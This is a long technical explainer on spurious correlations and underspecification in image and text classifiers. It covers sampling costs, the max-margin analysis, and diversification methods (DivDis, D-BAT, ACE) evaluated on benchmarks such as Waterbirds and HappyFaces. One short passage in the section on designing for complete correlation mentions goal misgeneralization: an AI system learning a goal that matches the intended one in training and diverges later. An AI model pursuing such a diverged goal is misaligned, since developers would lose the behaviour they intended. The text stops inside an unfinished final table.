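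Medical images have a similar problem because hospitals differ in their equipment and routines. *On calibration and out-of-domain generalization* (Shalit, 2022) describes tests in which the accuracy of COVID-19 detectors fell sharply across hospitals and datasets. The models often relied on features outside the lungs, such as whether the shoulders were visible, or the markers for the left and right sides of the body. These features have no clinical relevance, but they can still predict the label if, for example, most positive images come from one hospital and most negative images from another. The first hospital will also have X-rays of patients without COVID-19, but they are missing from the training data.

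In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) deliberately created this kind of correlation in Camelyon17, the collection of tumour images from several hospitals. They put the hospital feature in 90% of the images in the rarer class and 10% of those in the other. With few training images, the network relied partly on colour saturation, which reflected the hospital, instead of the colour temperature that distinguished the classes.

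Decisions about where to look can skew data within a single city. *Mining the Minoria* (Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) searched a dataset of Chicago crimes for groups with few records and poor predictions, and identified the North Side as one. Crime records depend partly on where the police patrol. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of research on spatial data lists "mental maps", people's implicit ideas about places, among the sources of bias. These ideas are shaped by history and prejudice, and can bring extra scrutiny to minority populations, for instance through predictive policing. Collecting more records in the same way may therefore preserve the imbalance.

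A model may do badly on a region with few records simply because it has seen too few examples, even if no feature points to the wrong label. Such a region is therefore not necessarily a minority group in the sense used for Waterbirds. The same is true of FMoW, where researchers often treat world regions as the groups. They want good accuracy in every region, and a model may need to take regional differences into account to achieve it.

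### The cost of random sampling

If a group makes up a share p of the source distribution, collecting n of its members takes n/p random draws on average. For 500 samples, this comes to:

| Group | Share | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water in Waterbirds | 3.8% | 13,000 |
| Waterbirds on land in Waterbirds | 1.2% | 42,000 |
| Blond men in CelebA | 0.85% | 59,000 |
| A group that a sample of 4,795 images could easily miss | 0.063% | 800,000 |

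The number of draws needed varies by chance. For waterbirds on land, its standard deviation is √(n(1 − p))/p, or about 1,850 draws, so a collector who wants to be 95% sure of getting 500 should plan for about 45,000 draws. A clinic that records 100 images a day would need about 14 months to collect 42,000, and checking them at one minute each would take 700 hours.

Existing class labels reduce this work because the collector only needs to check the backgrounds of the waterbird photographs. About 5% of these have land backgrounds, so finding 500 samples would require about 10,000 checks. The collection still needs 42,000 photographs because only 23% show waterbirds.

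A group can also be rare because its members must meet two conditions at once. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention that healthy patients usually far outnumber sick ones in clinical data, so even a well-represented subgroup may have few sick members. For example, if 1% of 10,000 patients have a disease and, independently, 5% belong to a subgroup, the subgroup will have 500 members but only about five with the disease.

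### Chance correlations in small samples

With only a few samples of one kind, features that have nothing to do with the label can appear to predict it. Hackstein and Bender consider a dataset with n positive samples and an irrelevant feature that is 0 or 1 with equal probability in every sample. The feature is 1 in all n positives with probability 2^(−n) and 0 in all of them with the same probability. The chance that all the positives share one value is therefore

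2 · 2^(−n) = 2^(1−n)

Each additional positive sample halves this chance. But an image has many irrelevant features, so a few of them may still match. The last column assumes 1,000 such features:

| Positive samples | Chance that one feature matches them all | Expected number of matching features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 63 |
| 10 | 0.20% | 2 |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.002 |

Even when the positives all share a feature's value, the feature is not a perfect predictor, since about half of the negatives will share that value too. Adding negatives makes this clearer and can help the model rule the feature out. Additional negatives are less useful when the feature is rare among them. Hackstein and Bender give the example of copyright tags, which may appear on some positive images and hardly any negative ones. Adding too many negatives also makes the classes very imbalanced,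 which causes problems in training.

Both effects appeared in the Camelyon17 experiment with the hospital feature, which used 100 positive images. Accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of class and hospital, was lowest with equal numbers of positives and negatives. It rose with a moderate surplus of negatives, then fell at 30 negatives per positive.

Their main results show how valuable the rare samples are. The F1 score combines the share of positives that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. These are the scores for ordinary networks trained on batches with equal numbers from each class, where C-Smile and C-Male are versions of CelebA with smiling and gender as the labels:

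| Training images | C-Smile | C-Male | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positives and 3,000 negatives | 81.3% | 82.2% | 86.8% |
| 200 positives and 2,000 negatives | 85.0% | 88.4% | 92.7% |

The networks did better on all three datasets with 100 more positives, even though they had 900 fewer images in total.

The calculation is about a rare class, but it also applies to a rare group. If a dataset has five waterbirds on land, they may all happen to face left or come from the same photographer. A method that gives these five images a large weight also amplifies such coincidences. Networks can learn such patterns from very few images. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested artificial patterns in datasets of at least 50,000 training images and found that one to three images with a pattern were enough for a network to associate it with a class.

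### Annotation costs and privacy

Even when a dataset already contains minority samples, someone has to find them. In Waterbirds, a person checking images at random would look at 20 for every minority image found. The perturbation test in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* flagged 462 training images, 169 of which belonged to a minority group, so checking only those would reduce the number to 2.7. But the test missed 71 of the 240 minority images, and the ones it finds may not be typical of the rest.

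Medical annotation needs scarcer expertise. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a board-certified radiologist record which pneumothorax cases had drains. Labeling the test set was enough to reveal the problem, but methods such as group DRO would need the same labels for the training set.

When the groups are made up of people, privacy concerns can make group labels hard to get even if annotation is affordable. Dehghankar and Asudeh note that datasets often omit attributes such as race for this reason, which also prevents the datasets' users from checking whether a model works for everyone. Crowdworkers can sometimes add a missing attribute to images if it is visible and someone has decided in advance which one to look for. They could not do this for an attribute like income, and guessing people's race or gender from photographs may recreate the information the data owner wanted to leave out.

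### Features that nobody has named

Annotators can label a spurious feature, such as a chest drain or an image background, only after someone has thought of it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of the data that may affect a model's performance. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) acknowledges that, outside partly synthetic experiments like its own, practitioners often lack these extra labels and do not fully know why a model is failing.

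One approach is to list all the relevant subsets in advance and label the test data accordingly. Professional bodies could agree on such lists, but a list protects only against problems people have already thought of. Comparing accuracy across the attributes in a hospital's records has the same weakness. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this comparison cannot reveal subsets that differ in an image property that the records omit.

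Another way to find a spurious correlation is to study the model's mistakes, which is how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem. A radiologist looked through the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraxes it had missed were in patients without a drain. Nobody had to suspect drains beforehand, but someone had to be able to recognise the pattern. The test set also had to include pneumothorax cases without a drain, which made up 20% of the positives.

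Clustering can make the search less dependent on the reviewer. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the network's internal features for the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the cases in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. The same procedure did not separate the known subsets in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. Dehghankar and Asudeh found that clustering fails on groups with very few members. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that training also encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation in the image, so a subset defined by that variation may not form a cluster.

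Dehghankar and Asudeh propose a different search for small groups. They look for combinations of features along which the data are lopsided, as measured by

skew = 3 · (mean − median) / standard deviation

A few unusual samples at one end of a distribution pull the mean towards them but hardly move the median, so they can produce a large skew even when they are too few to form a cluster. If the model also performs badly on these samples, the method passes the misclassified ones to a person, who decides whether they form a meaningful group. In a toy example with basketball players, a combination of height and salary singles out a group of mostly female athletes. The method still needs some members of the group in the data.

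### Can one simply collect the missing cases?

Collectors don't have to rely on random draws. Someone who wants waterbirds on land can go and photograph them, and 500 such photographs would replace a random collection of 42,000. If a group makes up a share p of random samples, targeted collection is cheaper as long as one targeted sample costs less than 1/p random ones. For waterbirds on land, a targeted photograph could cost up to 83 times as much as a random one.

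The objection holds for many spatial cases. Researchers can move a wildlife camera, or ask a hospital that supplied only positive X-rays for negative ones. It also holds for some temporal cases. If a hospital's records include the time of treatment, a collector can select X-rays taken before the chest drain was inserted. About one in five pneumothorax cases in the ChestX-ray14 test set is untreated, so even a random search would find some. The main difficulty there was realising that treatment mattered.

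*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* advises data collectors to gather as much metadata as possible, though it notes that this is not always feasible. The date, the scanner and the stage of treatment are usually much easier to record when someone takes the image than to reconstruct years later.

However, targeted collection can introduce new spurious features. Suppose a hospital obtains all its additional untreated cases from one emergency department with its own type of scanner. The type of scanner then predicts pneumothorax, much as the drain did. To avoid this, the hospital would also need images of patients without pneumothorax from the same scanner.

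The number of groups also grows exponentially with the number of spurious features. Two labels and k binary features make 2^(k+1) groups. One feature gives four groups, as in Waterbirds, but ten features give 2,048. Collecting 500 samples from each of those would require more than a million samples.

Randomising the conditions of collection avoids the need to fill every group separately. If a hospital assigned patients to scanners at random, a model couldn't use the scanner to predict the diagnosis, except through chance correlations in small samples. The same would be true of any quirk of the scanners, even one nobody has noticed. But this works only for conditions the collector is free to vary. Doctors can't insert drains into healthy people, or delay treatment to obtain more X-rays of untreated patients.

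Even with a large budget, a collector cannot obtain images of a treatment that does not exist yet or search for a group that nobody has thought of. Kehrenberg and colleagues list temporal, monetary, legal, regulatory and physical constraints on collecting more labelled data. Collectors can still gather unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used, which Kehrenberg and colleagues consider almost always far cheaper than labelled data. If that setting already contains the missing combinations, the unlabelled data will include some of them, even though nobody has identified them.

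## What changes when the spurious feature always accompanies the true one?

Without the 240 minority images, nothing in the Waterbirds training set indicates whether the labels refer to the birds or the backgrounds. Sorting the remaining 4,555 images by scenery would divide them in the same way.

### The near-optimal set

Lee and colleagues define the ε-optimal set as all models with an expected loss of at most ε. If ε is small, held-out source data hardly help in choosing among these models. When there are two labels and the loss is the error rate, exactly one of two models is wrong wherever they disagree, so any two models in the set disagree on at most a fraction 2ε of source inputs. For ε = 0.1%, that is at most two images in 1,000 on average.

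Under complete correlation, the set contains four rules even at ε = 0. One uses only the bird, one uses only the background, one predicts "waterbird" only if both indicate it, and one predicts "waterbird" if either does. The source data determine the label for two of the four combinations of bird and background, and the other two can each take either label, which gives 2² = 4 rules.

The number of rules that fit the training data grows quickly with the number of features. Lee and colleagues also use collages of four small images, each of which predicts the label on its own. If each image is one of two kinds, the training data cover two of the 16 combinations. A rule can assign either label to each of the other 14, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit the training data perfectly.

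### Why more source data cannot help

Two worlds could have the same images but different labelling rules. The correct label depends on the bird in the first world and on the background in the second. The rules agree on every image the source can produce, so the labelled training data look the same in both worlds.

1. A training procedure that receives only these data returns the same model in both worlds. If the procedure involves chance, it returns the same models with the same probabilities.
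2. Suppose it leads to the answer "waterbird" for a waterbird on land with probability q. That answer is right in the first world and wrong in the second, so the error rates are 1 − q and q.
3. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

Guessing achieves 50%, and a procedure can beat that in one world only by doing worse than guessing in the other. This holds for a dataset of any size. It also holds when the procedure includes cross-validation or tuning on held-out source data, because those steps use only source data.

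The argument fails if minority samples make up any positive share λ of the source, because their labels then differ between the two worlds. Even if λ were 0.1%, a random sample of 3,000 images would usually include at least one minority image, although standard training might make little use of it.

Daniels and colleagues state the problem for any number of concepts. In the source data, every concept is perfectly correlated with every other and with the label, while in the target data, any two concepts differ on some inputs. They call the choice of the intended concept "fundamentally underspecified".

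### Underspecified pipelines

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a whole pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a model. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. D'Amour and colleagues found that such models can behave very differently in use, though developers often treat them as interchangeable. Their examples come from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and predictions from health records.

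Underspecification differs from a structural mismatch between the training data and the setting where people use the model. The two-cue example, in which the spurious cue is right 95% of the time and the core cue 90%, has such a mismatch. A single rule performs best on the training data but is wrong for the minority group, and more data from the same source would still favor it. The problem is instead underspecified when the spurious cue always accompanies the core cue and the core cue is always right. The correct rule is then among those that perform best on the training data, and the tendencies of the training procedure determine whether the pipeline returns it.

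These tendencies can be similar across runs. Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently on Waterbirds-CC, the version of Waterbirds without minority images, and used labelled target images to choose the better one. Its worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Different random starting weights were evidently not enough to produce a network that reliably recognised the birds.

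### The max-margin classifier with and without exceptions

The max-margin classifier shows how a training procedure can determine, without evidence, how the two features are weighted. It has the smallest weights that give every sample a margin of at least 1. As in the simplest case Nagarajan and colleagues studied, the core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the spurious feature is +B or −B.

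The margin is w_core + B·w_sp for a majority sample and w_core − B·w_sp for a minority sample. When both must be at least 1, the smallest solution is w_core = 1 and w_sp = 0, so the classifier doesn't use the spurious feature. One minority sample per class is enough to produce this solution, even with a million majority samples, because copies of a sample add no new condition.

Without minority samples, only the condition w_core + B·w_sp ≥ 1 remains. The shortest weight vector that meets it is

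(w_core, w_sp) = (1, B) / (1 + B²)

and it gives minority samples the margin

w_core − B·w_sp = (1 − B²) / (1 + B²)

This is negative when B is greater than 1:

| B | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority margin | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |

At B = 2, the classifier gets every majority sample right and every minority sample wrong. The rule that uses only the core feature also fits the training data, but its squared norm is 1, compared with 0.2 for the classifier. At B = 0.5, the same procedure produces a classifier that gets every minority sample right. The difference could come from the choice of units alone, since measuring the spurious feature in units four times as large would change B from 2 to 0.5.

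Having one exception rather than none makes a sharp difference only when the data are noise-free and training never ends. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights approach the max-margin direction very slowly. For B = 2, one can solve the equations for gradient descent with very small steps, zero initial weights and the exponential loss. The classifier gets minority samples wrong at first. It starts to get them right after a training time (steps × learning rate) of about 7 for a minority share of 5%, 43 for 1%, and 470 for 0.1%, but never does if the share is zero.

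Nagarajan and colleagues simulated the case B = 1 with 2,048 training samples. The relative size of the spurious weight should have fallen to zero, but it seemed to stagnate even after long training, and it stayed higher when the correlation was stronger. They also trained max-margin classifiers on handwritten digits, where the core features vary within each class, and tested them with the correlation reversed. Accuracy declined gradually as the training correlation rose from none to complete. Real models can therefore fail well before the correlation is complete. Once it is complete, the training data no longer contain the information needed to repair the failure.

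### What happens to the earlier remedies

Without minority samples, group DRO and fixed weights have no minority loss to weight, JTT's first model makes no informative mistakes, and DFR has no balanced set to refit on. For IRM and REx, the correlation is the same in every environment. Annotating the backgrounds in Waterbirds-CC would not help, since the annotations would duplicate the labels. The test in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* could still find unusual images there, but none in which the background predicts the wrong label.

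Lee and colleagues tested three of the methods on datasets from which they had removed the minority groups. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| | Waterbirds-CC | CelebA: open mouth (spurious: lipstick) | CelebA: attractive (spurious: smiling) | MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| ERM | 7.0% | 57.0% | 41.1% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 51.2% | 59.8% | 40.5% |
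| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 61.3% | 39.8% |

On Waterbirds-CC, all three methods do worse than guessing. ERM scores close to zero, and a classifier that used only the background would score exactly zero. Group DRO may do better than ERM there because it balances the two kinds of bird, which keeps the network from favouring the more common landbirds.

Some of the other scores are above chance. This is compatible with the impossibility argument, because a procedure can do well when its built-in biases happen to favor the intended feature. It would do correspondingly badly if the other feature were the intended one. Lee and colleagues present the comparison as naive, since the designers of these methods had milder correlations in mind.

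### The case for designing for complete correlation

Some missing samples are impossible to obtain, such as images of a treatment that does not exist yet. Daniels and colleagues consider this situation particularly relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A system may learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but diverges from it later.

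Another argument for methods that work without minority labels is that nobody has to identify the spurious feature in advance. Li and colleagues observe that in many real settings the groups have no labels and nobody knows how they arose, which makes them hard to reweight or resample. A method that needs no minority labels can treat a chest drain, a background and an unknown scanner quirk in the same way, provided it can find a second rule that fits the training data.

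Such a method might also be useful when a few exceptions exist. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, training ends up following the spurious feature when minority samples are present but rare enough. The positives in a small class can also share an irrelevant feature by accident, which Hackstein and Bender attribute to "underspecification of positives".

However, the argument from time holds only once the new cases start to appear. Before the first patient recovers from a stopped heart, unlabelled hospital records contain no such patient either, so a method that relies on them has no examples to learn from. After that, the method may still become useful years before anyone can label the new cases, as with a five-year cancer outcome.

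### The case against

Perfect correlations may be rare in large datasets. If the minority share were 0.1%, a dataset the size of CelebA's training set would contain about 163 exceptions. Accidental matches also disappear quickly as the number of positive samples grows. The correlation is imperfect even in the pneumothorax data that Lee and colleagues use to motivate their work, where about one in five positive test images shows no drain.

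The benchmarks have complete correlations because researchers filtered the data. For CelebA, Lee and colleagues chose pairs of attributes, such as wavy hair and high cheekbones, then deleted every training image in the two minority groups. Wavy hair has no obvious connection with high cheekbones, so the deletion probably created most of that correlation. Experiments on such data show how a method performs under complete correlation, but not how often complete correlation occurs in practice.

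The benchmarks can fairly be defended as simulations, because filtering imitates a source that never produces the missing group, whereas the calculation for CelebA assumes a source that produces exceptions at some rate. But it is still unknown how common sources without exceptions are.

Labelling a few target images may also take less work than using a special training method. If the two candidate rules are already available, one correctly labelled minority image is enough to choose between them. If the mix rate (the share of target images on which the two features disagree) is 10%, 29 randomly chosen images have a 95% chance of including at least one minority image. If it is 50%, five images are enough for that chance. At a minute per image, labelling 29 images takes about half an hour.

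Those labels help less when someone has only one model and wants to retrain it. Lee and colleagues tested ERM and DFR with up to 128 labelled target images on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. Both did worse than Lee and colleagues' own method did with four labelled images. That method trains a set of disagreeing models before using the labels.

Ignoring exceptions that do exist can lower worst-group accuracy. On the original Waterbirds, which has 240 minority images, the best version of the method by Daniels and colleagues reached 70.9% worst-group accuracy using only the bird labels, well above the 51.1% of their ERM baseline. But the published figures for group DRO and DFR, which use group labels, are around 90%. A developer who can find and label a few hundred minority samples should therefore probably use them. Designing for complete correlation makes more sense when the source cannot supply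 such samples but they have begun to appear in the target.

### Information that can break the tie

The deciding information has to come from outside the labelled source data. It can take several forms:

- **Labels for disputed target samples.** A label for a waterbird on land rules out either the bird rule or the background rule.
- **Knowledge of which feature matters.** Lee and colleagues trained two models on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A heat map of a single training image showed that one model relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A person who knows that the vehicle is the core feature can choose the right model without any target labels.
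- **Controlled changes to the input.** Someone who knows that a gull remains a waterbird in a forest can paste gulls onto forests and keep the label.
- **Assumptions about the right rule.** A developer might expect it to be the more complex of two candidates, for example. The scale B in the max-margin example acts as an assumption of this kind, although nobody may have chosen it deliberately.
- **Unlabelled target samples.** These show which new combinations of features occur and where the candidate rules disagree, so they can greatly reduce the number of rules worth considering. They look the same whether the correct label depends on the bird or the background, so the final choice still requires one of the other kinds of information.

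## How can unlabelled data from the new setting separate the two features?

The labelled photographs in Waterbirds-CC never show a waterbird on land, but unlabelled photographs from the target distribution do. Several methods use the unlabelled photographs to train both a bird classifier and a background classifier, and a few labels are then enough to choose between them.

### Training classifiers to disagree

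Three methods follow this plan:

- DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate), from Lee and colleagues
- D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*
- ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), from Daniels and colleagues.

With two classifiers f₁ and f₂, each method minimises a sum of the form

source loss of f₁ + source loss of f₂ + λ · agreement between f₁ and f₂ on unlabelled target inputs

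The first two terms make both classifiers fit the labelled source data. The third would do harm on source photographs, because bird and background indicate the same label there, so any disagreement means that one classifier is wrong. But on a photograph of a waterbird on land, the two classifiers can disagree and both still fit the source data perfectly, because one can use the bird and the other the background.

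Ordinary training rarely produces a pair of classifiers that rely on different features. In a small test with three equally useful input features, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three, while the classifiers trained with DivDis relied on different ones.

The three methods measure agreement differently, and each measure works best at a particular mix rate (the share of target inputs on which the features conflict).

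### Independent predictions: DivDis

DivDis trains one network with several final layers, called heads, which share all the other layers. Counting the inputs on which two heads differ would be a simple measure of disagreement, but Lee and colleagues object that a head could differ from another everywhere by giving the opposite answer, and still use the same feature. They therefore train the heads to make statistically independent predictions, so that one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Their measure of dependence is mutual information:

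MI = sum over all labels a and b of p(a, b) · ln[ p(a, b) / (p₁(a) · p₂(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of target inputs for which head 1 predicts a and head 2 predicts b, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares for each head separately. The sum is zero when the predictions are independent and positive otherwise.

A head that classified every target image as a landbird would also reduce the mutual information to zero. An optional term prevents this by keeping the share of target images that each head classifies as waterbirds close to an assumed value, such as the share in the source data.

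### Maximal disagreement: D-BAT

D-BAT trains separate networks one after the other. The first is an ordinary ERM network. The second fits the labelled data and also tries to contradict the first on every unlabelled input. The penalty for one such input is

−ln[ p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and so on. If both networks are 99% sure of the same label, the bracket is 0.0198 and the penalty is 3.9. If they are 99% sure of opposite labels, the penalty is only 0.02.

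Pagliardini and colleagues derive this from a worst case. Since the target labels are unknown, any rule that fits the source data could be the right one. The second network approximates the rule under which the first would make the most mistakes, so together they cover more of the possible rules. For a simplified case with two binary features, Pagliardini and colleagues prove that if the first network uses one feature, the second will use the other. The proof requires unlabelled inputs in which the features conflict.

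### The effect of the mix rate

Suppose there are 100 target photographs, half of them showing waterbirds and half of them with water backgrounds. At a mix rate of 0.1, 45 show waterbirds on water, 45 show landbirds on land, and five show each of the conflicting combinations. If bird and background were independent, there would be 25 of each combination. The mutual information between a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier is therefore

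0.9 · ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 · ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.37 nats

(a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). For a general mix rate r, it is ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r):

| Mix rate | Conflicting photographs out of 100 | Mutual information of the correct pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.69 |

The correct pair minimises the DivDis measure only at a mix rate of 0.5. At 0.1, independent heads would have to disagree on 50 photographs, but the correct pair disagrees on only ten. The other 40 disagreements would have to come from photographs in which bird and background match, where at least one head would then be wrong. The source loss discourages this, because these photographs resemble the labelled ones. But the two terms now conflict, and the correct pair no longer minimises the total loss.

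D-BAT has a larger mismatch at this mix rate, because its penalty is lowest when the pair disagrees on all 100 photographs. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair minimises D-BAT's disagreement term only at a mix rate of 1. For DivDis, they show that the ideal mix rate depends on how common the labels are. If a share p of the target inputs has label 0 for one concept and a share q has label 0 for the other, the ideal rate is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. In one version of MultiNLI with a mix rate of 0.1, the ideal rate is 0.21.

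*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Changing the weight λ or training more classifiers did not make up for the loss.

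Even at the ideal mix rate, a method can find the wrong pair of rules. A rule that predicts "waterbird" only if both features indicate it fits Waterbirds-CC perfectly, and so does a rule that predicts it if either feature does. These two rules disagree on exactly the same photographs as the bird rule and the background rule, so D-BAT's penalty is the same for both pairs. If the first network uses only the background, the second will learn to recognise the bird. But if the first network requires both features, the second will accept either, and neither will be right on all four groups. DivDis can distinguish the pairs because, at a mix rate of 0.5, the mutual information is 0.08 for the wrong pair and zero for the correct one.

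This may help explain why D-BAT did poorly in Daniels and colleagues' tests on datasets where neither feature is much simpler than the other. On those datasets, training does not strongly push the first network to rely on only one feature.

### Selective disagreement: ACE

ACE trains its heads to disagree only on the inputs where they already come closest to doing so. The user supplies a lower bound on the mix rate. With 100 target photographs and a lower bound of 0.1, split evenly between the two conflicting combinations, each training step works as follows:

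1. For every photograph, ACE computes the probability that head 1 predicts "waterbird" and head 2 "landbird". If head 1 gives "waterbird" a probability of 60% and head 2 gives it 30%, this is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The probability of the opposite combination is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.
2. It ranks the photographs for each combination and selects the top five.
3. It treats the combination as the right answer for those five. If the example is among them, its loss is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.7 = 0.87. Training lowers this loss by making head 1 more confident of "waterbird" and head 2 more confident of "landbird".
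4. It updates the network and ranks the photographs again.

The remaining 90 photographs do not affect the disagreement loss, so the heads can agree on them. If the correct pair is 99% confident everywhere, its loss on each selected photograph is only 0.02. Ranking the two combinations separately also excludes the pair of "both" and "either" rules, because those rules disagree in only one direction.

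Setting the lower bound too high brings back the earlier problem. With a bound of 0.5, ACE selects 25 photographs for each combination, although only five of each exist. The correct pair has a loss of 4.6 on each of the other 20, so its average loss over all 25 is 3.7.

A bound that is too low is less harmful. If the mix rate is 0.5 and the bound is 0.1, the correct pair still has almost no loss, but so does a pair that separates only five of the 25 photographs in each combination. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair minimises the ACE loss as long as the bound for each combination does not exceed its true share, though other pairs may minimise it too.

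In practice, ACE selects examples within each training batch and raises the bound gradually from zero. For unbalanced data, it can rank both combinations in a single list. A single list suits Waterbirds, where landbirds on water make up about 40% of the target and waterbirds on land about 10%, but it removes the protection against the "both" and "either" rules.

The jump in loss can also be used to estimate an unknown mix rate, by running ACE with several bounds and keeping the highest one that does not raise the loss much on held-out source and target inputs. The signal was very strong on the artificial datasets and moderate on the realistic ones. However, Daniels and colleagues chose the threshold for an acceptable rise using the true mix rates and test results, and they call the procedure somewhat ad hoc.

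### Choosing the final classifier

Choosing between the disagreeing classifiers requires more information. In DivDis, a person provides it by labelling the target inputs on which the heads differ most, and the head that gets the most of these right becomes the final classifier. The standard is 16 labels, but one was enough on the images of digits and vehicles. Labelling random inputs instead is less efficient, because the heads agree on many of them, but it can be done before training.

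Pagliardini and colleagues keep the network with the higher validation accuracy. When the correlation is complete, this picks the right network only if the validation data contain minority samples. They also tested averaging the networks' predictions, which makes the combined prediction less confident where the networks disagree.

For ACE, Daniels and colleagues recommend either using a few target labels or keeping all the heads and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. In their main experiments, they used the test labels to decide which head represented which concept.

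None of these choices can help if no classifier in the set has learned the core feature. Benoit and colleagues therefore consider training the more critical stage, and in their tests they assumed that the user always picks the best classifier.

### Results for DivDis

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the datasets from which they had removed all minority samples. The first column of results repeats the best score among ERM, JTT and group DRO:

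| Worst-group accuracy | Best earlier method | DivDis without the label-share term | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 47.1% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| CelebA: open mouth | 59.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: attractive | 61.3% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | 40.5% | 67.6% | 71.5% |

DivDis also did better with four target labels than ERM or DFR did with 128. However, it had unlabelled target images, which the other two did not. For Waterbirds-CC, these were the 1,199 images of the original validation set, about half of which belong to a minority group. The experiment therefore shows that very few labels are needed once hundreds of unlabelled minority images are available. It also used a mix rate of 0.5, where DivDis works best.

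The gain was much smaller on the chest X-rays, where the correlation with drains arose naturally. On pneumothorax cases without a drain, DivDis had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.717 for ERM and 0.721 for pseudo-labelling, which trains a network on its own confident predictions for unlabelled data. On cases with a drain, DivDis scored 0.902 and ERM 0.904. Lee and colleagues also selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half of them showed a drain, which requires knowing about the drains and annotating them.

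### HappyFaces

Aligned AI, a company that works on this problem, built a benchmark called HappyFaces that focuses on low mix rates. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry "HAPPY" and the others always carry "SAD". The unlabelled images contain all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word.

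The score is the accuracy of the two classifiers, averaged over equal numbers of the four combinations. Two identical classifiers that always classify the word correctly would score 75%, because they would get every word and half of the expressions right. Only scores above 75% are therefore evidence that an algorithm has separated the features.

The benchmark measures success by the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate, and by the average score for mix rates from 0 to 30%. The company's method, unpublished at the time, scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over the range. The company compared it with DivDis, which was at a disadvantage because the whole range lies below the mix rate at which DivDis works best.

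A reader who commented on the announcement argued that HappyFaces is really a clustering task. The reader's simple version sorts the unlabelled images into four clusters and uses the labelled data to identify the two familiar ones, A (smiling, "HAPPY") and B (not smiling, "SAD"). That leaves clusters C and D. One classifier groups A with C and B with D, and the other groups A with D and B with C. The reader did not expect this version to win because the clustering step ignores the labels, so they suggested a form of clustering that uses them.

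This is a fair description of where the extra information comes from. Daniels and colleagues make a similar assumption when they argue that the boundaries of human concepts run through regions with few inputs. ACE favours such boundaries by making its heads confident. But clustering is hard when the mix rate is low, because C and D would have only about five members each per 100 images. It also depends on whether the network represents the conflicting images distinctly. Clustering would still produce two candidate classifiers, and by the impossibility argument, choosing between them takes outside information.

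### Results for ACE

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ERM on six datasets with complete correlation. The three artificial datasets were a grid of points and two sets of images that joined a handwritten digit to a second picture. The other three were versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They set the target mix rate to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, trained every configuration three times, and measured how accurately the two heads captured the two concepts. They ran ACE with a lower bound of either 0.1 or 0.5.

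With a bound of 0.1, ACE did best of all at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above and poorly below that. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as the theory predicts. ACE therefore depends less on one exact mix rate than the other two do, but neither bound worked best throughout, so a user who doesn't know the mix rate can't be sure of choosing the better one.

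They also tested the original Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete. Both heads learned from the bird labels, and half of the target images were minority images:

| | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group accuracy for birds |
|---|---|---|---|
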